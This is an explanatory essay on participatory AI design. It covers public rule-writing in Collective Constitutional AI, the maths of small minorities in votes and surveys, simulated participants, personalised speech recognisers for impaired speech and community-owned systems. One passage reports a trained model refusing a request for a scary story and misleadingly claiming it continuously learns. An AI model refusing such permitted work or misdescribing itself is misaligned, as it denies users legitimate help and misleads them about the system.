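Members of the public can also write the rules themselves. In Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and region, but the survey company could not match the sample by race. The researchers also admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because trials without this filter had produced too many unusable answers. The filter probably improved the answers, but it also excluded people with little exposure to the technology.

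Participants used Polis, an online tool on which people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, and participants submitted more than a thousand others. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant statements, leaving 275. Participants cast 38,252 votes, or roughly 140 per statement, so a group making up 2 per cent of participants would have cast about three votes on each.

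The researchers ranked the statements by how much agreement they had across different groups of voters. They took statements from the top of the ranking until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in the rules Anthropic already used. This made the two lists easier to compare, but the length of Anthropic's list then determined how much public support a statement needed. They then merged similar statements and rewrote them as 75 instructions for choosing between answers.

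Huang and colleagues used Constitutional AI, a training method in which a language model picks which of two answers better fits a principle, and these choices replace many of the human ratings. They trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same.

The two lists shared about half their ideas. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on answers that are easy to understand. Earlier focus groups with marginalised Americans, in the STELA study, also cared more about impartiality than developers did. Since a broad sample shared this concern, it looks more like a difference between developers and the public than a concern specific to marginalised groups.

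The public's list also had a principle, missing from Anthropic's, that favours answers that are accessible and adaptable for people with disabilities. It began as three statements from participants. This is the best evidence in the project that a small group's concerns can survive a mass vote. Anyone could raise the issue, and most people were willing to support it.

Both models did equally well on tests of language understanding and school mathematics. A test of social bias used questions that lacked the information needed to answer them, to check whether the models relied on stereotypes. The public's model did better in all nine categories, with a comparatively large improvement for disability. But the test does not show whether disabled people found the model easier to use, and the researchers had no direct measure of how well it followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody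 had yet investigated whether models trained in this way follow specific principles.

Some principles that seemed harmless when participants voted on them had odd effects. One favoured the "least scary" answer, and the model then refused a request for a scary story. Another favoured learning from mistakes, and the model misleadingly told a user that it continuously learned and improved. Participants had voted without seeing examples of how a model might apply the principles.

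Anthropic's list had four principles about not offending people from non-Western or less industrialised countries. The list the public voted for has none, although one of the researchers' opening statements called for respect for non-Western perspectives. It also lacks another of their statements, that the AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities. All the voters lived in the United States, so the people abroad whom Anthropic's four principles were meant to protect had no vote.

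Huang and colleagues did not break the results down by demographic group, partly to protect privacy and partly to avoid claiming to speak for anyone. The results therefore don't show how disabled participants voted on the disability principle, or whether any minority consistently lost.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is a kind of majority rule, in which the principles most participants chose also govern those who disagreed. Huang and colleagues chose their scoring method partly to prevent that. How well the method works for a small group depends on how the software sorts the voters.

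### Twenty people in a thousand

Suppose a company asks a random sample of 1,000 people whether a voice assistant should answer as soon as the speaker pauses. Two per cent of the population have speech difficulties that make them pause often, so the sample includes about 20 of them. All 20 reject the rule, but 95 per cent of the other 980 accept it, so it has 93 per cent support overall.

The usual margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where *p* is the share who agree and *n* is the number of people. It is largest when opinion is evenly split, at about ±3 percentage points for the whole sample and ±22 for the group of 20. If ten of the 20 had accepted the rule, the true share in the group could plausibly be from 28 to 72 per cent.

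A unanimous vote is more informative. If all 20 reject the rule, probably no more than about 17 per cent of the group would accept it. The company's survey therefore contains good evidence that this group objects, but the company will miss it if it looks only at the 93 per cent.

Polis scores each statement using a measure called group-aware consensus. Polis sorts voters into opinion groups and estimates the chance that a member of each group agrees with the statement, as (agree + 1)/(votes + 2). The added 1 and 2 keep the estimate from being exactly 0 or 1 when a group has cast only a few votes. Polis then multiplies the groups' estimates together, so strong opposition in any one group lowers the score.

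| How Polis sorts the voters | First group | Second group | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 form their own group | (931 + 1)/(980 + 2) ≈ 0.95 | (0 + 1)/(20 + 2) ≈ 0.045 | 0.04 |
| 14 of them join a group of 700 and 6 join a group of 300 | (652 + 1)/(700 + 2) ≈ 0.93 | (279 + 1)/(300 + 2) ≈ 0.93 | 0.86 |

Collective Constitutional AI used a cut-off of 0.723. By that standard, the rule clearly fails if the 20 form their own group and easily passes if they don't, even though nobody's vote changes.

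The second case is much more likely for a small minority. Polis has data only on how people voted, not on their speech. It places voters on a two-dimensional map, with people who voted alike close together, and divides the map into clusters. In Anthropic's exercise it found two clusters, one nearly twice the size of the other. People who differ from the majority on one rule about pauses, but vote like everyone else on the rest, will end up scattered among the larger clusters.

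Even a minority that forms a cluster can only block a rule. If all 20 want the assistant to wait longer and 60 per cent of the others agree, the score is about 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57, and the proposal fails. Very vague statements also score well, because hardly anybody could object to them. For example, one of the public's 75 principles favours the response that is "most acceptable".

### Oversampling and citizens' panels

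Researchers who want reliable figures for a small group can oversample it, which means recruiting more of its members than a random sample would contain. The company could survey 200 people with speech difficulties and 800 without. This would reduce the margin of error for the group from ±22 to ±7 points.

The group would now make up 20 per cent of the sample but still only 2 per cent of the population, so the company has to weight the answers to estimate what the population thinks. Each of the 200 members of the group counts as 0.02/0.20 = 0.1 of a person, and each of the 800 other respondents as 0.98/0.80 = 1.225. If both groups vote as before, weighted support for the rule is 0.98 × 95 + 0.02 × 0 = 93 per cent, the same as without oversampling.

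Oversampling therefore gives the company better information about the group, but weighting removes the extra influence its members would otherwise have. The rule still passes unless the company considers the group's answers separately. For instance, it could decide in advance to reconsider any rule that most people with speech difficulties reject.

Kirk and colleagues oversampled by region for PRISM. Outside the United States and Britain, most people on their recruitment platform lived in Europe or North America, so they ran 33 separate national studies with quotas that gave each region similar numbers of participants. Quotas only work for characteristics that the recruiter records, and Anthropic's survey company could not offer one for race. Quotas also cannot reach people whom the entry requirements exclude, such as those who did not know enough English to join PRISM or OpenAI's exercise.

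A citizens' panel includes far fewer people than a survey, so a small group may have nobody on it. A random panel of 40 has a 55 per cent chance of including anyone from a group that makes up 2 per cent of the population, and a panel of 100 has an 87 per cent chance. Organisers can reserve seats for small groups, which is oversampling on a smaller scale.

But one person can achieve more on a panel than in a survey. Someone who describes being cut off by their bank's phone line might persuade the other 39 members to reject the rule, whereas in the survey their objection is one vote in a thousand. Huang and colleagues suggest that letting participants deliberate could have produced more considered principles than voting alone. However, the person might say nothing or give way to the majority, so a single reserved seat is a risky way to represent a group.

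Even when the public helps write the rules, the effect of people's contributions on the model is "neither guaranteed nor transparent", according to Suresh and colleagues. They argue that there is a limit to how far communities can shape a general-purpose model.

### Language models as stand-ins for people

Some researchers now ask language models to answer as if they were members of a particular group. Delgado and colleagues found that projects short of time or money often relied on proxy participants, both human and algorithmic. A simulated survey costs very little, can be repeated as often as the researchers like, and can spare real people from reading abusive text.

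Simulation is attractive for studying small groups because a researcher could simulate 1,000 people with speech difficulties instead of finding 20. The margin of error would appear to fall from ±22 points to ±3, but the smaller figure would only measure how consistent the model's answers are. If the model is wrong about the group, running more simulations will not reveal the mistake.

The strongest evidence for simulation comes from studies that start with a lot of information about real individuals. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. The model predicted their answers to a large social survey 85 per cent as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Simulation might save people from answering the same questions repeatedly,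 but researchers still have to recruit and interview them first.

Most simulations give the model much less, often just a label such as "a blind woman aged 40". In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) tested this approach by comparing four models with 3,200 human participants across 16 demographic identities. They found two main faults.

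Language models that stand in for people can misportray small groups. People seldom state their identity when they write online, and much of the text that mentions blindness comes from people who can see. A model asked to answer as a blind person may therefore reproduce what sighted people imagine blindness is like. Wang and colleagues found that models' answers were often closer to outsiders' impressions of a group than to what its members said.

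The second is flattening: simulated members of a group differ from each other less than real ones do. Developers train language models to predict likely text, so the models tend to produce common answers. If 60 per cent of blind people preferred spoken descriptions and 40 per cent preferred braille, a model that always gave the most likely answer would simulate only people who preferred speech. This is especially damaging in participatory design, where one unusual experience may reveal a fault.

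Newer models are far more capable than the ones in that study, but greater capability may not solve the problem. Binz and colleagues (2026) report in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* that the further training that turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant also makes it worse at imitating people. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) similarly describes a gap between satisfying people's preferences and imitating people.

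Recent projects therefore try to tie simulations more closely to real data. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) compares simulations with different levels of access to such data. Agarwal and colleagues started from a values survey of 156,658 people in 92 countries. They used language models to turn individuals' answers into imaginary chatbot requests, each with one reply the person would supposedly prefer and one they would not. The first release of their dataset, PLURAL, contains about 500,000 of these examples, based on the answers of 100 people in each of 20 countries.

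Training a model on examples from one country moved its answers closer to that country's profile in a separate study of values, with up to 27.7 per cent less error than the best alternatives. Evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan also found the trained models' answers more representative of their national values. The examples preserved much of the variety among people within each country, which is some evidence that the method does not flatten their differences.

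None of this shows that PLURAL represents minorities accurately. The evaluators judged which answer was more typical of their country, so a model that gave everybody the majority's view could do well. Each national sample of 100 would contain about two members of a 2 per cent group, and the researchers matched the samples by sex, age and education, not by religion, ethnicity or disability. They also trained models for Malaysia and Zimbabwe, but the recruitment platform had too few participants there to evaluate them. Researchers are most tempted to use simulation in places like these, where they have the most trouble finding people to check it.

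Better simulations could also make companies less willing to consult people. Dalal, Hall and Johnson (2024), in *Provocation*, imagine a company that pays Vietnamese people once to help improve its image generator. Textbook publishers might then stop consulting and paying Vietnamese people because the software depicts their culture well enough. A convincing simulation of people who stutter could similarly lead a company to cut its budget for research with them.

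Simulated participants are still useful for testing a draft survey, for example to find questions that people could misread. Before a team relies on them to learn what a marginalised group wants, it needs to compare their answers with those of real members, so simulation doesn't remove the need to recruit people from the group.

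## When is a design for one person or one community better than a design for everyone?

AI is less accurate the further someone is from the average, according to Treviranus (2024) in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) vs. Difference*. Treviranus founded the Inclusive Design Research Centre in Toronto and has been asking people since 1979 what they need to thrive. In an interview for This is HCD's *The Human Starburst* (2026), she says that when she plots the answers, about 80 per cent of the needs cluster in the middle and the rest spread out around the edges, where disabled people's needs tend to be.

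This is an informal collection, so the 80 per cent is not an estimate for any particular population. Disabled people's needs differ from each other as well as from the average, so even a designer who wants to serve "disabled users" may find no single design that suits them all.

Suppose 100 people share a voice assistant that waits the same length of time for everyone. Ninety-eight of them need it to wait one second, one person who stutters needs four seconds, and one who speaks slowly after a stroke needs seven. If the company sets the wait to the average, 1.09 seconds, it is about right for the 98, but the assistant cuts off the other two. If the company counts each of those two people ten times, the average rises to 1.76 seconds, which makes the assistant slower for the 98 and is still too short for the other two.

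The obvious solution is to let each user set the pause. Treviranus calls this "one-size-fits-one". In the Inclusive Design Research Centre's *The Three Dimensions of Inclusive Design, Part One*, she explains that a building's entrance forces compromises on everyone who uses it, but a website can give each visitor a different design. She wants these individual versions to be part of the ordinary product. A separate product for disabled people costs more, needs its own maintenance and soon stops working with other software.

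Treviranus also claims that AI decisions will favour the average even if the training data includes disabled people in proportion to their numbers. In 2013 she tested software for self-driving cars on footage of a friend who crosses junctions by pushing her wheelchair backwards. Every system decided to drive on. The developers added more data about people in wheelchairs, and the systems made the same decision with greater confidence, because they had learned that wheelchairs move forwards.

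That test shows that more data of the wrong kind can make a system worse, but not that the systems would have failed if the developers had added footage of people moving backwards. A large model is also more flexible than a single pause setting, since it can respond differently to different people. The best evidence on when a shared model is enough and when people need their own comes from speech recognition.

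### A speech recogniser for one person

Researchers usually measure speech recognition by its word error rate. They add up the words that the recogniser gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, then divide by the number of words the person said. If somebody says "turn on the kitchen light" and the recogniser writes "turn on the chicken light", the rate is one in five, or 20 per cent. The rate can exceed 100 per cent if the recogniser inserts many words.

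Google's Project Euphonia has collected recordings from people with speech impairments since 2019. *Personalized ASR Models from a Large and Diverse Disordered Speech Dataset* (Tomanek and MacDonald, 2021) describes how the team made personal speech recognisers for about 430 of them. For each person, the team took a recogniser trained on typical speech and trained it further on that person's recordings. The team changed only the lower layers of the part that processes sound, because most of these speakers differed from others in how their words sounded rather than in which words they used.

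In *Automatic Speech Recognition of Disordered Speech*, Green, MacDonald and colleagues (2021) report that speech recognisers adapted to individual speakers had a median error rate of 4.6 per cent on short commands such as "Turn on the TV" across all severities of impairment, compared with 31 per cent for recognisers not adapted to the speaker. For people with severe impairments, the median fell from about 89 to 13 per cent. The personal recognisers also made fewer errors on average than speech professionals who transcribed the same people, although a relative who hears the person every day might do better than the professionals.

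Most people in that study had recorded far more speech than they would want to for an ordinary app. *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition Trained on Small Disordered Speech Datasets* (Tobin and Tomanek, 2021) therefore tested how little recorded speech would be enough, using recordings from 195 people. It counted a recogniser as successful on home commands if its error rate was 15 per cent or lower, the level at which Google's voice assistant carried out about 80 per cent of such commands.

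| Speech impairment | No recordings | 50 phrases (about 4 minutes) | 250 phrases (about 18 minutes) | All recordings (typically 2 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 45% | 93% | 96% | 99% |
| Moderate | 10% | 60% | 81% | 94% |
| Severe | 10% | 27% | 47% | 69% |

Four minutes of recorded speech was enough to give nearly everyone with a mild impairment a usable personal recogniser. Among people with severe impairments, almost a third still lacked one after making all their recordings. Conversation was harder to recognise, and only 52 per cent of severely impaired speakers reached an error rate of 20 per cent, even with all their recordings. The people who most need a personal recogniser therefore have to record the most, though many have conditions that make recording exhausting. Recording two hours of audio takes much longer than two hours, and participants needed four to seven hours to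 record 1,500 phrases.

Good results on recorded phrases do not guarantee good results in daily life. *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech* (2026) found that having a sentence in the training data was linked to a larger drop in errors than having the speaker in it. A recogniser may therefore seem to have adapted to somebody's voice when it has partly memorised the test phrases. Tobin and Tomanek avoided this by testing people on phrases left out of the training data.

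Even phrases new to a speech recogniser can be too easy a test if people read them aloud. For *Adapting Foundation ASR Models to Dysarthric Speech* (Huber, Kernahan and Waibel, 2026), a German speaker with dysarthria read fairy tales for 92 hours. Dysarthria is difficulty controlling the speech muscles because of damage to the nervous system. Training Whisper, OpenAI's free speech recogniser, on 1.4 hours of the recordings cut its error rate on this speaker's reading from 128 per cent to 15.8 per cent.

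However, the error rate was still 38 per cent on what the same person said while using the app in everyday life. Training on 22.5 hours of recordings brought it down to 16.1 per cent, and using all the training recordings of read speech brought it down to 7.8 per cent. A team that tested only on fairy tales might have stopped recording after an hour or two and given this person a recogniser that got more than one word in three wrong.

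### Improving the shared recogniser

Many people would rather have a recogniser that works without having to record their speech first. In *Towards a Single ASR Model That Generalizes to Disordered Speech*, Tobin, Tomanek and Venugopalan (2024) trained one of Google's large shared models on about 1,000 hours of Euphonia recordings mixed with roughly 100,000 hours of other speech. Adding the Euphonia recordings lowered the error rate for every level of impairment, from 10.7 to 7.3 per cent for mild, from 29.5 to 19.6 for moderate and from 48.1 to 31.3 for severe. The model still recognised typical speech just as well.

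This is strong evidence against Treviranus's broadest claim. If the training data includes enough people far from the average, a shared model can get better for them without getting worse for everyone else. But the evidence also supports her view that such models work less well for these people. The shared model would still get nearly a third of a severely impaired speaker's words wrong, whereas someone with a mild impairment may have little reason to spend an evening recording phrases.

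On a smaller set of phrases, the shared model's error rate fell from 28.8 to 17.5 per cent, while personal recognisers reached 11.3 per cent. Personal training probably helps more than this comparison shows, because Tobin and colleagues used an older and much smaller model for the personal recognisers.

Newer methods combine the two approaches. In *The Universal Personalizer*, Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a single model that adapts to each user from a few examples of their speech, which avoids training and storing a separate model for each person. Its error rate on Euphonia recordings was 13.9 per cent, compared with 17.5 per cent for a model that did not adapt.

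A speech recogniser for a group can also be a good starting point for a personal one. In *Idiosyncratic Versus Normative Modeling of Atypical Speech Recognition* (2025), researchers first trained a model on many people with dysarthria and then adapted it to each person. This worked better with 128 recordings from the individual than 256 recordings did without the group model, so starting from the group model more than halved the number of recordings each new user needed to make.

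### When the user is also the designer

In most of these projects, people with speech impairments supplied the data and engineers made the decisions. Paulo Condado, a Portuguese researcher with cerebral palsy and dysarthria, built a recogniser for his own speech. He and his long-time collaborator Fernando Lobo describe it in *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (2026).

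Condado recorded 765 passages in his office, 3 hours and 22 minutes in all, using a webcam's microphone. He trained Whisper on a desktop Mac with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of additional numbers. For example, a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights. LoRA could instead train 16,000 numbers, arranged in one 1,000 × 8 matrix and one 8 × 1,000 matrix, and add the product of the two matrices to the original weights. But Huber and colleagues found that LoRA resulted in between 15 and 39 per cent more errors for their speaker than training the whole model.

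The error rate fell from 30.4 to 12.4 per cent on 100 test sentences that Lobo wrote without seeing Condado's training sentences. Condado then wrote a phone app that repeats what he says in a synthetic voice, on average less than two seconds after he finishes. He uses it to order coffee and to explain research ideas. Some errors disappear when the phone reads the text aloud, because the wrong words sound the same as the right ones, as with "I scream" and "ice cream".

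Condado was a user of the app he built, and this affected its design. He already had software that spoke whatever he typed, but he types slowly and most people did not wait. He also prefers his own voice to a synthetic one. With the new app, listeners hear him first and then the synthetic voice. An engineer who considered only the error rate might have tried to replace his voice.

Not everyone can or wants to do this. Condado has programmed since childhood and has a doctorate, and Condado and Lobo acknowledge that they do not yet know whether people without their expertise can repeat the process. They tested the recogniser formally only in a quiet office, and it works noticeably worse in noisy places.

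A person can also shape a tailored design without writing any code. The speaker in Huber and colleagues' study contributed a lot to the design of the app, which offers three ways to start and stop recording, including one suited to people with impaired movement. AI coding tools could make such small adjustments take less work. The team used AI code completion for some of its software work but does not report how much time it saved. Even with these tools, somebody with a severe speech impairment still has to make the recordings.

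### Systems for one community

A community's main reason to have its own system may be control rather than accuracy. Such a system may also need far less data. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, organised the campaign that collected 300 hours of Māori speech, which was enough to build speech recognition because the system only had to serve one language community. By comparison, OpenAI trained the largest version of Whisper on about 5 million hours.

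A global company might one day recognise Māori speech more accurately, but that would not give Māori speakers the control they gained by keeping the recordings and setting their own rules.

Masakhane, an online community of researchers working on African languages, takes a different approach to ownership by making its work open source, so anyone can use and modify it. It has built translation systems for more than 45 languages, according to TechCabal's *How Google wants to teach AI Africa's 2,000 languages*. In an earlier project covering more than 30 languages, people without formal training helped create new datasets and tests. Elmqvist and colleagues cite this as evidence that participatory research does not have to stay small. The number of languages does not measure how good the translations are or how many people use them.

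Because Masakhane's work is open, a student in Nairobi can build on it without asking permission, and a foreign company has much the same freedom. Google has also released WAXAL, a collection of speech in 27 African languages, under a "highly permissive license" (Siyavora and Diack, 2026, *WAXAL*). A community that most needs to interest more developers in its language may prefer such a licence, while one that fears exploitation may prefer the Māori approach.

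Compromises are also possible. Suresh and colleagues describe UbuntuAI, an exploratory project in which African artists contribute their work to a shared collection that companies would pay them to license. The artists would give up some control but receive an income, provided that companies cannot simply take the same pictures from the internet.

A system for one community can still fail people within it. Someone in Kenya with impaired speech may get little help from a speech recogniser trained on typical speech in their own language, or from one trained on impaired speech in English. The Centre for Digital and Language Inclusion is collecting impaired speech in Kenyan languages to build recognisers for these speakers, according to GDI Hub, a disability innovation organisation. The centre had already run a pilot in Ghana. Such a project needs people who know the language and people who know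 the impairment, and the best participants know both.

### How many people make a shared design cheaper?

Whether to build one shared system or many separate ones is partly a question of cost. Suppose a shared system costs *S* to build and a further *a* to adapt for each person, while a separate system costs *b* per person. For *n* people, the shared system costs *S* + *an* and separate systems cost *bn*. Separate systems are cheaper when

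n < S / (b − a)

To use invented prices, if a shared system costs £200,000 plus £500 per person to adapt, and a separate system costs £5,000 per person, separate systems cost less in total for groups of up to about 44 people (200,000 / 4,500). If a separate system costs only £1,000 per person, that limit rises to 400.

| People | Shared system with adaptation | Separate systems at £5,000 | Separate systems at £1,000 |
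|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | £210,000 | £100,000 | £20,000 |
| 44 | £222,000 | £220,000 | £44,000 |
| 100 | £250,000 | £500,000 | £100,000 |
| 400 | £400,000 | £2,000,000 | £400,000 |
| 1,000 | £700,000 | £5,000,000 | £1,000,000 |

Cheaper programming makes separate systems more attractive only if it cuts the cost of small projects by a larger percentage than the cost of large ones. If AI coding tools cut all three costs by 80 per cent, the limit stays at 44 people, because both halves of the fraction shrink by the same proportion. Small projects may well see the larger cut, since a large product also involves expenses such as legal work and customer support that coding tools do little to reduce.

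Designing for one person is also more affordable when somebody has already paid for a shared system that can be adapted. OpenAI built Whisper and released it for free, so Condado had to pay only for the adaptation. Building a recogniser from scratch would have cost far more. Most "personal" recognisers are adapted from a shared one, so getting a tailored design may depend on whether a company lets others modify its model.

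The calculation assumes that both options work equally well. They often don't for people with severe speech impairments, and a cheap shared recogniser that gets a third of their words wrong is poor value. For people with mild impairments, the shared recogniser may already work well enough without adaptation or a separate system.

### What the sum leaves out

Upkeep can change which option is cheaper. Suppose a shared system costs £200,000 to build and £20,000 a year to maintain, while a separate system for each person costs £500 to build and £500 a year to maintain. On building costs alone, separate systems are cheaper for fewer than 400 people. With five years of upkeep, the shared system costs £300,000 and each separate system costs £3,000, so separate systems are cheaper only for fewer than 100 people.

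Personal recognisers need upkeep, partly because voices change. Google turned its Euphonia research into Project Relate, an Android app that makes a personal recogniser from 500 recorded phrases. Google's *Help center* warns that the app becomes less useful over time if someone's voice is changing quickly, as can happen with a progressive disease. The app no longer accepts new users, and although existing users can continue, they depend on Google's willingness to maintain it.

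Treviranus argues in the interview that designing for the whole range of needs from the start costs less in the medium to long term, because a flexible system needs fewer repairs and lasts longer. She mentions economic modelling but gives no figures. The claim is plausible for basic choices such as letting users change the pause, which may be expensive to add to a finished product, but less plausible for rare needs that would each require new data.

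Each separate system also needs its own testing. A million users will soon find a fault that affects one in ten thousand requests, but with a personal system, the only person who can discover the fault is the person it harms. Even if a recogniser makes no dangerous mistakes in 100 test sentences, its true rate of dangerous mistakes could plausibly be as high as 3 per cent.

How much a system's mistakes matter depends on what the system does. Condado and Lobo cite research showing that Whisper sometimes writes whole phrases that nobody said, and does so more often for people with aphasia, a language disorder. An app that reads Whisper's transcription aloud would speak these phrases as if the user had said them. Condado can hear the mistake and repeat himself, which is usually enough when he is ordering coffee. He and Lobo compare their work to that of people with diabetes who build their own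 automatic insulin systems, where a mistake could be far more serious.

Privacy can favour a design for one person or a design for everyone, depending on where the software runs. Condado's phone sends his voice to a computer that he controls, so no company receives recordings that reveal his health condition. Huber and colleagues run their recogniser on a remote server because a phone would be too slow. Google uses the recordings people make for Project Relate in its own research as well as for their personal recognisers. In a small community, removing someone's name from a recording may not stop their neighbours from recognising the voice.

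Tailored designs may also reduce the pressure to fix the mainstream product. Gautam (2024), in *Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism*, argues that personalisation encourages people to struggle with their own version of a system instead of finding out what they have in common with others. For example, 500 customers who stutter and use the same voice menu can complain to the bank together. But if each has an app that gets them past the menu, the bank may stop hearing about the problem, and customers without the app are worse off than before. Accessibility standards can keep some pressure on the bank even if customers stop complaining.

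However, personal designs can also help improve the shared one. The Euphonia recordings that made hundreds of personal recognisers possible later reduced errors in Google's general model. This worked because people had contributed their recordings to a common collection. Condado's recordings stay on his own computer, which protects his privacy but means they can't be used to improve Whisper for anyone else. He and Lobo have at least published their method, so others can repeat the work without access to his recordings.

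### Why participation and scale conflict

Few communities can afford to build everything themselves, but global products can rarely be adapted to every community. In *Participation versus scale*, Young, Ehsan and colleagues (2024) identify three conflicts between how companies develop commercial AI and how participatory projects usually work.

A company builds a model centrally and sells it in many countries, while participatory projects spread development among people in particular places. A team in California can fix a voice assistant for every user at once, but it is unlikely to know why callers in one town keep hanging up.

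Companies and participatory projects also define groups differently. A company can define a group from its data, such as all users whose voice commands fail more than half the time. That group may include people with strong accents, people with bad microphones and people who stutter, who have no reason to meet or agree on anything. Participatory projects tend to work with people who identify themselves as a group, so they may leave out someone who stutters but has never thought of it as part of their identity.

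The remaining conflict is that companies usually want public input to make a better product, while people in the participatory tradition value public involvement for its own sake.

Young and colleagues do not think these conflicts are permanent. Commercial AI became global because companies spent heavily on the infrastructure that extends a system from one setting to another. Participation has had no comparable investment, which could pay for lasting community organisations, shared datasets and people who translate between engineers and residents. This is a good answer to the first two conflicts but a weaker one to the third, since a company with better ways of consulting people still has no obligation to do what they want.

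### The participatory ceiling

Suresh and colleagues are more pessimistic about general-purpose models. They reviewed how developers had sought outside input, including through ratings, public rules and red teaming, in which outside experts try to make a model misbehave. Most of these methods consulted or included people but gave them little power. For example, an expert who finds a dangerous answer can report it, but the developer decides whether to change the model.

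They call this limit on communities' influence a "participatory ceiling" and give two explanations for it. First, companies control the models and have little incentive to share that control, particularly if they are not legally liable for what happens when others use the models. Second, the models are supposed to work everywhere, whereas people know most about their own circumstances. A teacher can easily discuss the risks of using an AI tutor in their classroom, but would find it much harder to say whether a model should put being respectful above conveying clear intentions in every conversation.

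The first cause could change if governments made developers liable or gave communities legal rights. The second would remain even if a charity or a government owned the model. It may become less severe as shared models, such as newer speech recognisers, get better at adapting to individuals, because developers would then have fewer reasons to impose one answer on everybody. But developers would still decide what users can adapt.

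### A shared layer for each field

Suresh and colleagues propose adding a layer on top of a general-purpose model instead of trying to give every community control over the model itself. They call this layer the "subfloor", after the surface that builders lay between a foundation and the finished floor. It consists of the data, adapted models, tests and rules for one field, such as healthcare. Charities, local governments, unions or community groups would own it. Organisations would build applications on top, and the people affected would help decide what those applications do.

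One of their examples is software that listens to a medical appointment and writes a summary for the patient's record. It has to work for many dialects and accents without making medical mistakes or repeating stereotypes. The developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to know enough about each group of patients. A single clinic knows its own patients but may have very few recordings of some dialects, and it would waste money repeating tests that other clinics had already done.

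In the subfloor, patient organisations would pool recordings from their communities. An organisation in a mainly Black community could collect recordings of African American Language, identify maternal health as an area of particular risk, and ask Black midwives which mistakes to look for. An organisation for Asian American immigrants could contribute recordings of other accents and ask for tests on conversations about mental health. Together they would adapt one speech recogniser and test it for both sets of risks.

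Each clinic would then decide with its patients and staff whether to use the software. If it did, it could add its own tests to the shared ones and let patients refuse to have the software listening in the room. Sharing tests could also save money. In a hypothetical example, 50 clinics that each spent £20,000 on testing would spend £1 million in total. If they shared £100,000 of common tests and each spent £4,000 on local ones, they would spend £300,000.

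A subfloor could also restore some of the bargaining power that people lose when everybody has a separate system. Suresh and colleagues suggest that a journalists' union could negotiate with AI developers over the use of its members' articles, which a single writer could hardly do. A group of patient organisations could tell a developer that none of their clinics will buy its model until it fixes a fault.

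These cases are hypothetical, although Suresh and colleagues discussed each one with an expert in the field. The Speech Accessibility Project partly puts the same idea into practice. Google's *New ways we're making speech recognition work for everyone* describes how the University of Illinois is working with advocacy groups and technology companies to collect impaired speech that many developers can use. But the university decides who may have the data, so the speakers have less control than they would over a subfloor they owned.

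Adding a layer also makes it harder to say who is responsible when something goes wrong. If the software leaves a symptom out of a patient's record, the fault might lie with the original model, the pooled recordings or the clinic's own changes. Suresh and colleagues leave this question open. They also warn that a subfloor that covers too broad a field, such as the whole English language, could concentrate power again, with a few large organisations speaking for everyone else.

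Somebody also has to decide which groups the subfloor should include. A Black patient who stutters might be missed by both the organisation collecting African American Language, if it recorded only fluent speakers, and the one recording people who stutter, if most of its speakers were white. Clinic staff would then have to notice that the software doesn't work well for this patient, and perhaps have the speech recogniser adapted to the patient's voice.

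## Does participation change what is built?

People who take part in AI projects can usually influence the interface, but seldom the model or the system's purpose, and they almost never get to decide that the system shouldn't be built. Researchers have hardly tested whether participation makes the finished system better.

### What participants could influence in 80 projects

Delgado and colleagues reviewed 80 research papers on AI projects that used participatory methods and interviewed 12 people who had written such papers. For each project, they recorded which decisions the team had opened to participants.

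| What participants could do | Projects out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Help design the user interface | 80 |
| Help shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Help shape the model | 8 |
| Take part throughout the project | 3 |
| Rule out AI as the solution | 0 |

Participants could help shape the model by advising on which information it uses, what it optimises, or, in a fraud detector for example, the score at which it flags a claim.

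None of the 80 teams in the review offered communities the choice to turn AI down, but this result partly reflects how the researchers chose the papers. They included only papers that described the design of an AI system, so a project whose participants had talked the team out of using AI at the start would probably not have qualified. The review therefore can't show how often communities turn AI down.

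Of the 68 projects that asked people for their preferences or values, through methods such as surveys, interviews and role-play, 57 had only one round of contact. If one of these teams misunderstood an answer, the person who gave it had no later session to correct the mistake. Project leaders chose the participants in 74 of the 80 projects, and only six teams built relationships with a community and let those relationships guide the choice.

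Many of the interviewees had wanted to do more. One had to fit participation around senior managers' performance targets. Academics had to publish quickly and find funding, and some projects had to fit into a single semester. An interviewee from industry admitted, "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", but thought this was better than nothing. Delgado and colleagues disagree that some participation is always better than none, because a token exercise can replace a more serious one.

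Even when people take part, what they say may not reach the engineers, because each intermediary can leave something out. Some teams used proxy participants, such as teachers playing children or actors playing patients. Others relied on user experience specialists to talk to participants and report back. One interviewee on the technical side of such a project said of the participants, "I hardly got to talk to them at all."

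These figures describe what teams allowed participants to influence, which may differ from what changed. A team could invite comments on its model and then leave it unchanged, or ask only about the interface but learn something that leads it to retrain the model. The review also covers mainly computing conference papers, in which teams described their own projects.

More recent Scandinavian case studies by Elmqvist and colleagues include a project with much the same division of labour. The researchers chose the AI methods themselves, then designed the physical and visual interfaces with participants. In a school project, however, pupils labelled texts that the team used to train a model further, so they influenced how the model behaved without needing to understand its mathematics.

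### Why the atlas gives a different picture

Mushkani's 2026 atlas of 131 participatory AI projects seems to show that people have much more influence than the earlier review found. It records participation in defining the problem in 65 per cent of projects, whereas only 10 per cent of the projects in the earlier review let participants shape the system's purpose. The atlas can count a project at several stages.

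| Stage with documented participation | Projects out of 131 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the problem | 85 | 65% |
| Governance | 72 | 55% |
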